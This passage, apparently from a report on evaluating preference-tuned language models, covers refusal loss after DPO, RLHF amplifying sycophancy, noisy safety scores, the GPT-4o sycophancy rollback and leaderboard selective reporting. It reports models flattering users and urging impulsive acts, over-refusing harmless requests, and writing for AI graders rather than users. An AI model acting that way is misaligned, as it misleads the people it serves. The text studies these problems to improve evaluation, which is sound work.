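The most direct evidence on human feedback comes from Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They started with a 1-billion-parameter model whose SFT data included examples of refusing harmful requests. They then applied DPO, using either about 20,000 votes from users of Chatbot Arena or 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had rated. After SFT, the model refused 89.5% of harmful requests, averaged over three collections. This is how many percentage points it lost during DPO, averaged over three training runs:

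| Harmful requests from | Loss with human votes | Loss with UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| BeaverTails | 10.2 | 33.0 |
| XSTest | 15.5 | 51.9 |
| Average | 9.1 | 32.2 |

Tuning on real people's preferences made the model less safe by this measure. Tuning on UltraFeedback caused a larger loss, but that run had about three times as many training steps, so the difference doesn't show that AI feedback is worse. Training without preference pairs can also cause a loss. When Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the same model to find greatest common divisors, it lost 16.9 points. Further training of any kind may reduce refusals if nothing in it rewards them.

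They also compared two versions of the model that differed only in whether pretraining ended with web text or text about safety. After SFT, the two refused 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful requests. After DPO on UltraFeedback, they refused about 57% and 64%. The SFT scores didn't predict this difference, so a safety test done before preference tuning can't replace one done after it. The version that refused more harmful requests after DPO also refused more harmless ones.

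These models were small and had little pretraining. A version with about 80 times as much pretraining still refused 99.7% of the AdvBench requests after DPO, so a developer using a modern model would probably see smaller losses than those in the table.

Preference pairs written for safety can make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model tuned to refuse harmful requests in Hausa refused 40.5% of harmless ones after SFT. Adding DPO cut this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful request.

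Other attempts went less well. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) calls DPO "a trade-off operator, not a uniform upgrade", because it moved different models in opposite directions. One Llama run refused 29.5% of harmless requests and 94.9% of harmful ones, while another did worse on both counts, refusing 74.8% and 89.3%. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts at DPO on a small Portuguese model, none of which stopped it from complying with harmful requests. Likelihood displacement can even make such training backfire, as it did for the two models that DPO was supposed to make more cautious.

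Whether DPO helps therefore depends heavily on the preference pairs and the starting model, and the developer has to measure both kinds of refusal before and after tuning.

### False statements and sycophancy

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) covers other aspects of safety. The researchers tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, using SFT and then either PPO or DPO. The share of immoral actions the models failed to condemn fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. But accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by about a quarter, and the share of stereotypes the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%. The models also leaked private information more often, while the toxicity of their writing hardly changed.

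Most of the drop in truthfulness and rise in stereotyping came from SFT, so a comparison that began after SFT would have missed most of both changes. The increase in leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO.

The results on morality and stereotypes may also have a common cause. Every action in the morality test was wrong, and the models had to say whether it was against human morality, so "yes" was always correct. In the stereotype test, "yes" was always the bad answer. A model that had simply learned to say "yes" more often would have improved on the first test and done worse on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had become more inclined to agree with users.

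Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this can happen. Suppose that a user states a false belief and that a share $p$ of the untuned model's answers agree with it. Ideal RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales. The share of agreeing answers changes by

$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}})}{Z}$$

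where $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that agree, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over those that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all answers.

For example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correcting one. Tuning then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, or about 2.7. If the model agreed 30% of the time before, it will agree 54% of the time afterwards. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the figure rises to 2.7%, so a model that is confident of the facts has little sycophancy to amplify. Because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores, a few very highly rated flattering answers can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

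To see how often reward models score agreement above correction, the team added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the team sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. A PPO-tuned model was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from. A reward model that scores corrections higher on most prompts can therefore still encourage a good deal of sycophancy.

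A sycophancy test should include each question both with and without the user's mistaken belief. Otherwise, a wrong answer may only mean that the model doesn't know the right one. The results can also depend on how agreement is scored. Lu and colleagues scored the same questions in three ways, two based on the model's probabilities and one on its written answers, and the ranking of their models changed with each method.

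A sycophancy score also can't replace a refusal score. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), an intervention on a model's internal workings made it less sycophantic but didn't consistently make it refuse harmful requests more often.

### How much a score moves by chance

Two studies from Canada's National Research Council show that safety scores can be fragile. Both concern supervised fine-tuning in general rather than preference tuning, but a developer would use the same benchmarks and judges to test a DPO model.

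In the first study, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary sets of instructions, with anything about safety removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, and saved the model after each of five epochs. With some extra runs, this produced 150 checkpoints. They tested each checkpoint on the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and measured the share it fulfilled.

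Tuning made both models less safe on average with either dataset, but the size of the effect varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests.

With 440 prompts, the usual 95% intervals for those two scores are about 69% to 77% and 78% to 86%, which don't overlap. Someone who had run two training methods once each and got these scores would have reported a significant difference, although both scores here came from the same method. The intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for random variation between training runs.

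Scores also varied when the team tested a single model five times, because the model picked its words partly at random. They generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. For example, a model scolded the user for a hateful request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, made the Llama models more harmful on average, but with an unlucky seed, a single training run could have suggested the opposite.

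In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured this kind of variation in four released models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Some of the changes came from the judge, which occasionally labelled identical answers differently.

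For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer's label matched the majority of the 20 labels 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt when the model always picks its most likely word, three at a low temperature, and around ten when a test combines several temperatures.

This advice is good for finding a model's usual response, but a majority vote can hide harmful answers. If a model refuses a request four times out of five, the majority label is "refusal", even though a fifth of the people who make that request will get a harmful answer. It is safer to report both the share of all answers that were harmful and the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer.

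The instability also varied widely by type of request. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, while requests about self-harm nearly always got the same label. An overall score can therefore change a lot just because a benchmark contains more copyright requests.

### When the benchmark or the judge decides the result

In the second Canadian study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics and science quizzes. They then gave each model 1,840 unsafe prompts from four sources. Llama Guard classified each answer as harmful or not. For the models tuned on general instructions, a second judge checked whether the answer complied with the request.

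The source of the prompts could reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had a much lower harmfulness rate than the original model on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on prompts from BeaverTails. A developer who used only one of these benchmarks could have honestly reported either an improvement or a decline, depending on which one they used.

The choice of judge mattered too. As training went on, the smallest Llama model's harmfulness rate fell while its compliance rate rose. Both can happen because a model can respond to an unsafe request without giving dangerous help. Fraser and colleagues had found that two models both "fulfilled" a request for insults, although one wrote a stream of abuse and the other made a mild remark about the economy. Compliance is the stricter measure, and it can count a careful, useful answer as a failure.

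Some models tuned on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions lost the ability to write ordinary text and replied to unsafe requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard still labelled many of these replies as unsafe, which means that much of these models' measured harmfulness came from incoherent replies rather than dangerous ones. The version of Qwen-3-4B that did best on a science quiz had a measured harmfulness rate of 49%, against 27% for the original model.

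Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring how predictable the answers are to another language model, since gibberish is hard to predict. Preference tuning on full-length answers is less likely to leave a model answering in single letters, but over-optimised models can also write badly. A spot check of a few dozen of the answers behind a safety score would quickly reveal such a problem.

### Bounding one model and comparing two

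Even with a perfect judge, a safety test needs enough prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) separates two tasks that developers often confuse, showing that a model's rate of harmful answers is below some limit and showing that it is lower than another model's.

A test for harmful answers can be fairly small. By the rule of three, if a model answers about 300 independent prompts without giving a harmful answer, that is good evidence that its rate of harmful answers is below 1%.

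But this limit holds only if the model gets through all 300 prompts without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of doing so, and even at 0.1% the chance is 74%. A developer who expects a few failures needs a larger test to establish the same limit.

The second task is much harder. Suppose that the old model's rate is $p_1$ and the tuned model's is $p_2$. For a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, with 80% power, the number of prompts for each model is

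$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If tuning halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, $n$ is about 3,680 for a one-sided test and 4,670 for a two-sided test. The two-sided test is the better choice after preference tuning because the rate may well have gone up. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the one-sided test has a power of only 22.6%, so it would miss the improvement more than three times out of four.

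A comparison of two models' failure rates has to detect a difference smaller than the old model's rate, and both measurements contribute noise. On 520 prompts, we would expect the old model to fail about 5 times and the new one between 2 and 3 times. Chance alone typically moves the gap between two such counts by nearly 3, which is as large as the gap itself. On 3,680 prompts, the expected counts would be about 37 and 18, and chance would typically move the gap of 18 by only about 7.

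Kaur's calculation assumes that the two models' failures are unrelated. If both models answer the same prompts, their failures will probably overlap, and the developer can count only the prompts on which the models' results differ. In the best case, the tuned model never fails where the old one succeeded, and roughly 1,300 prompts would be enough, which is still far more than most safety benchmarks contain.

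Common faults are much easier to compare. Detecting a fall in over-refusal from 40.5% to 11%, as in the Hausa experiment, takes only about 30 harmless prompts per model.

### Very rare harms

For some harms, such as serious help with a weapon, even one failure in 10,000 requests would matter. Kaur calculates how often a model would pass a test without a single harmful answer:

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
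|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would show no failures on a test of that size about four times out of five.

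A safety test with no failures can be quite informative about common harms but nearly worthless for rare ones. Suppose a developer thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts with no failures, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%, because a model with either rate would usually pass.

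Enlarging a benchmark soon becomes impractical, and the alternative is a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. A team of expert testers might find a certain harm in 90% of attempts on models that are capable of it, and report it falsely in 10% of attempts on models that aren't. An attempt that finds no harm would then be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the testers reported the harm equally often with both kinds of model, finding none would not be evidence of safety. To know which is the case, they have to try the procedure on a model known to be capable of the harm. Kaur finds that laboratories rarely publish the result of such a check.

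A clean test result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks are meant to resemble misuse rather than everyday conversation, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but a low rate of unsafe responses on a benchmark can't be taken as the rate among a model's users.

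### What a credible safety evaluation reports

Many published safety results leave out the figures needed to interpret them. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials.

Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were more harmful than the refusal. The number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

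A credible report on a preference-tuned model would include the following, for the model before and after tuning:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Harm categories | The number of prompts and harmful answers in each category |
| Scoring rule | Whether the test counts compliance or harmful content, who or what judged it, how often people agreed with the judge, and how incoherent answers count |
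| Repeated samples | The number of answers per prompt, the temperature, and the harmful share of both answers and prompts |
| Training seeds | The number of training runs and the score of each |
| Harmless prompts | The share that the model refused |
| Truthfulness and sycophancy | Separate rates, with and without a mistaken belief in the prompt |
| Intervals | The uncertainty in each rate and in the change, and the smallest change the test was designed to detect |

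Each category needs its own count because a large benchmark can have few prompts in each one. SORRY-Bench has only ten basic prompts in each of its 44 categories, too few to rule out even frequent failures.

The number of training runs to report depends on the claim. A claim that a tuning method makes models safer needs several runs, since a single run may produce a safer model by chance. Fraser and colleagues used five per setting, and Lu and colleagues used three. A developer who only wants to know whether one finished model is safe enough to release can spend the whole budget on testing that model.

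The intervals should account for similarity between prompts as well as repeated answers. Many benchmarks contain groups of prompts written from the same template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the rest. With groups of ten and a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. At that size, even a run with no failures can't show that the failure rate is below 1%.

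## What deployed systems have shown

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave once people use it. In the best-documented case where this prediction failed, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company had checked and why it launched the update anyway.

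### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using several reward signals whose relative weights affect the result. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each click rates a single answer instead of comparing two, as a preference pair does. The clicks are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also give a thumbs-up to an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they weakened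 the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If a developer adds one new signal with a weight of 15%, the honest answer keeps a lead of

$$0.85 \times 0.2 - 0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.125$$

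With all three, the lead becomes

$$0.55 \times 0.2 - 0.45 \times 0.3 = -0.025$$

and training starts to favour flattery. Testing the signals one at a time would not have revealed the problem. (OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and some of its changes weren't reward signals.)

Before launch, the developer checked the update in four ways. The last was an A/B test, in which some users get the new model, the rest keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups.

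| Check | What it measured | Why it missed sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Spot checks by expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Some testers worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
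| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Someone who receives flattery usually has no harmful intent |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users may like agreement, so flattery can improve all three |

Another weakness of the A/B test was that one of its measures, thumbs ratings, was now also a training reward. The new model would probably have scored better on that measure even if it had not become more useful. The same problem arises when a model judge has also labelled the training pairs.

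The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone. It chose to launch, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's system message to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter statement, OpenAI blamed the fault on too much attention to short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had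 500 million weekly users.

### Did spot checks beat the metrics?

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". There is some support for this reading, since the testers' unease is the only warning before launch that OpenAI describes, and the company concluded that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its metrics.

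But the testers did not report that the model agreed with people too much. OpenAI had never made a test for sycophancy part of its release process, even though its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, the Model Spec discouraged it, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

A test for sycophancy needn't have been large. If the update had raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 10% to 20%, about 200 suitable prompts per model would have given an 80% chance of detecting the change. The case is therefore better evidence against leaving a known risk out of the metrics than against metrics in general.

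It is also hard to say how seriously OpenAI should have taken the testers' unease, because that depends on how often they feel uneasy about good updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault and testers say that 80% of the faulty ones feel off. If they say the same about 40% of the good ones, the probability that an update they dislike really is faulty is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.4} \approx 18\%$$

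If testers say it about only 5% of good updates, the probability is 64%. OpenAI's account gives no record that could be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, and any record would have been short, since the company had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if testers had raised no false alarms on four good updates, their true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 53%.

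It makes sense to investigate a signal this uncertain. OpenAI could have asked the testers which answers bothered them, identified what those answers had in common, and counted how often it occurred in a larger sample. It did much the same later, when a few mentions of goblins led it to count how often they occurred.

A single case reported after the event can't show whether spot checks are generally more reliable than metrics. People heard about this update because it failed. Nobody writes a public post-mortem when testers dislike an update that turns out fine, or when they approve one with a fault that nobody notices. Hindsight also makes a vague remark sound like an accurate prediction. The cause is also uncertain, because OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removes the changes one at a time and no figure for how sycophantic the model had become.

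### What developers have measured since

OpenAI promised to give spot checks more weight and to improve its metrics. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for users who wanted to try some models early and give feedback.

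The first figures came three months later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, the models had these sycophancy scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

On a fixed offline test, the fast version of GPT-5 had a sycophancy score 64% lower than GPT-4o's. Some improvement was likely, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. Early A/B tests gave more convincing evidence. In a random sample of answers to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast version of GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The offline test therefore predicted the change in real use fairly well.

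However, readers can't tell from the card whether a different grader scored the live answers. If the same grader scored both sets of answers, neither result would include the forms of flattery it fails to detect. The card also gives only the relative change on live traffic. A 69% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

OpenAI's later work has focused on conversations where agreeing with the user could be dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that its models now gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* described a new test protocol that OpenAI had developed with over 80 licensed experts. The protocol includes everyday relationship problems, where a chatbot that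 always takes the user's side can make things worse. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety rules 99% of the time, up from 86% for earlier ones.

The drop in failures from 14% to 1% is a large improvement, and long conversations test this risk better than single answers do. But the test measures how models handle self-harm, and a model could do this well and still praise a bad business plan. The same article cites some outside support from the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage delusions or dependence.

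OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety tests built from difficult real conversations, and warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. In the card's fixed tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, a practice that would also improve a sycophancy test.

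Anthropic tests for sycophancy by having a Claude model play a user over dozens of exchanges. Another model grades the conversation, and people check some of the grades. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. In July 2026, it said Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model yet on a broader automated audit of behaviour.

These figures all come from developers who compared new models with their own older ones. A Stanford study, which Губайловский described in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* in November 2026, tracked known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had become worse. This could be consistent with the developers' figures if their tests and the Stanford study count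 different behaviour as sycophantic, or if progress at a few companies isn't typical of the field.

Tests that start with an empty conversation can also miss sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of chat history from 38 users. A memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even when the context was invented. The sample is small and the effect varied between models, but OpenAI had also seen memory worsen GPT-4o's sycophancy in some cases. Tests of a model that remembers its users should therefore include some memories.

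Users still disagree about ChatGPT. A journalist ran five small tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* (September 2026). In one, the journalist said that social media had made people happier, and ChatGPT partly agreed. The journalist then claimed the opposite in a new chat, and ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes". Reversing the opinion is a good way to test for sycophancy, but one pair of answers can't show whether ChatGPT was being sycophantic or the second claim was closer to the truth. A proper test would repeat this with several hundred opinions.

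### What an A/B test can and cannot detect

An A/B test uses people's real prompts, and because chance decides who gets which model, a consistent difference between the groups must come from the model. It can also be very precise. Suppose each model receives 100,000 ratings and about 80% of them are thumbs-up. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.18 \text{ percentage points}$$

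if the ratings are independent, so a rise of half a point would be statistically significant. But half a point gained through flattery looks exactly like half a point gained through better help.

The ratings also come only from users who choose to click, and they may differ from the rest. The ratings usually come too soon to capture delayed harm. A user may give a high rating to advice to quit a job, then regret following it a month later, after the test has ended. Customers' ratings of the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues studied had the same problem.

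Usage is also hard to interpret, because people may return to a model because it helps them or because they have grown attached to it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that the release of GPT-5 revealed how strongly some users had bonded with ChatGPT's models. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, so a model can improve by a written standard and still disappoint people who liked the old one.

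A/B tests are still worth running. For GPT-5, OpenAI used one to measure sycophancy directly by sampling answers from both models, which gave a much more relevant result than a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To detect delayed harm, a developer would also have to keep the two groups of users separate for longer and ask them later how things went.

### Public votes and Chatbot Arena

Few developers have enough users for an A/B test, but a public voting site can supply real prompts and many judges. On Chatbot Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, and the two models stay anonymous during the vote. The site converts the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model. If one model's score is $d$ points above another's, the expected chance that it wins a vote between them is

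$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of such votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%.

Chatbot Arena's voters are self-selected. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes them as a large community of model enthusiasts, who may not want the same things as a company's customers. They also vote on what they have just read and rarely have to live with the consequences. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries, rather than performance on long tasks with real stakes. This is a little too dismissive, since voters can often tell when code doesn't run or an answer misses the point, though they can't reward accuracy they can't check.

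Another objection to the public ranking is selective reporting. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of how much difference this could make, in which the same model was entered twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The site's operator, LMArena (now Arena), replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise.

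A company that tests many versions of a model and picks the best score benefits from noise. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high on average. Arena gives a similar estimate of about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. Eleven points would raise a model's win rate against an equal rival from 50% to less than 52%, which is enough to gain a few places in a crowded ranking but not to make a poor model look excellent.

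Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect and got much larger gains, though their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena fairly objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. In a real trial with two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1097 and 1059, but even those intervals overlapped slightly.

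The main disagreement is about versions that do differ. Arena sees no problem if a company uses the votes to find its best model. Singh and colleagues reply that the version voters like best on the site may not be better elsewhere. When they raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

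As Arena noted, Arena-Hard relies on a model judge, so this doesn't prove that human voters would have liked the models more. It does show that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style prompts without improving as much elsewhere. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, because several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and Arena was defending its product.

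Arena promised that if more than ten models had gone through private testing in parallel, it would label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. New votes are a good way to correct a lucky score, for the same reason that a developer should retest the best checkpoint on new prompts. They don't help if the model has been fitted to the tastes of the site's voters, because the new votes come from the same community.

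### Grading real work by hand

Combining many benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. The research group Epoch AI merges results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie for first place. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that Epoch gave these and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Astra averaged 65% against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, 17 points below Fable. No model fully met the standard on any task.

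The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. Someone who does the job every day can recognise these faults, but a benchmark with short, fixed answers would probably miss them. The models also rated their own output above better human work, so using them as graders would have been risky.

The 17-point gap between Fable and Astra measures work quality. It doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning on either model, because they come from different companies and differ in every stage of their training. The tasks and the standard also came from a single organisation. The same method can be used to evaluate preference tuning. It is slower than a spot check but much more informative, because people who know the work judge complete results against a stated standard. Epoch AI had earlier called this kind of evaluation underrated,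 in an essay about trying to get AI agents to do three tasks from Epoch's own work.

Users' complaints about Astra agree with a separate and more careful test, although people who post their opinions are no more a random sample than Chatbot Arena's voters. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that feedback was mostly negative despite the model's high scores. He thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly but poor at working out what the user wanted. At the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

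## An evaluation plan for one tuned model

Few teams have OpenAI's testers or Epoch AI's patience, but a small team can still find out whether its own model has improved. Consider an invented example. Three people at an online shop want a 7-billion-parameter model to answer customers' questions. They have 10,000 preference pairs on 4,000 prompts, in which the shop's support staff chose the better answer. They run DPO on all the pairs, try ten prompts, prefer the tuned model's answers on eight, and want to announce that it is "better aligned with human feedback". (This team and its results are fictional, but the published studies used for comparison are real.)

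The model could have won eight out of ten comparisons without having improved. The team also trained on every pair, so it can't even check how well the model fits new pairs from the same source. The simplest remedy is to plan the evaluation and then train again.

### Before training

The team splits its data by prompt rather than by pair, because one prompt often supplies several pairs. Sencar and colleagues, for example, got 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts. Suppose a prompt has three pairs and the team holds out a random tenth of all pairs. For any held-out pair, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is

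$$1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$$

so nearly all the "new" pairs would be about familiar prompts. The team instead assigns 3,200 whole prompts to training, 400 to a development set and 400 to a final set.

Related prompts should go in the same data split. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) used DPO to teach a model to summarise hospital stays. They split their records by patient, with 72 patients for training, 8 for development and 20 for testing.

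Next, the team looks for near-duplicates by searching for long runs of words that appear in both sets. *UltraFeedback* (2023) found 48 overlapping samples by searching for shared runs of 13 words, but it checked only three test sets and advises users to check their own. Weng and colleagues also required a shared detail, such as a title or a name, so that two prompts wouldn't count as duplicates just because both asked for a report. They removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts.

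Such a search can miss paraphrases, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns. The team can catch these by comparing vectors that represent each prompt's meaning. *RouteLLM* (2024) used this method with a similarity threshold of 0.95 and discarded the matching test prompts. The shop would do better to discard the matching training prompts, because customers often ask the same things and a test without those common questions would no longer represent what customers ask.

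The team then writes down how it will decide whether the tuned model is better. Its main measure is the model's win rate against the version just before DPO, on 300 customer questions that arrived after the pairs were complete. Support staff who labelled none of the pairs will judge the answers blind. The smallest gain worth having is a win rate of 60%, which takes about 200 decisive comparisons to detect. The team expects ties on a third of the questions, so 300 should be enough. It will call the model better if the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is above 50%, which takes 114 wins out of 200. The model must also stay within the team's limits on harmful answers and false statements, whatever its win rate.

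A team can still change a written plan if it records the change before seeing any results. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), the researchers found that their preference data was invalid after they had registered the analysis, so they rebuilt the data and recorded why before training any DPO model. They also tested their code for an accidental swap of chosen and rejected answers, which would not have stopped the training from running.

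### Choosing a checkpoint and opening the test

The team saves four checkpoints and compares their answers to the 400 development prompts, using a model judge corrected with a small human sample. The choice of checkpoint can matter a lot. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, the win rate of one DPO setting declined from 71.8% to 53.2% by the fifth epoch.

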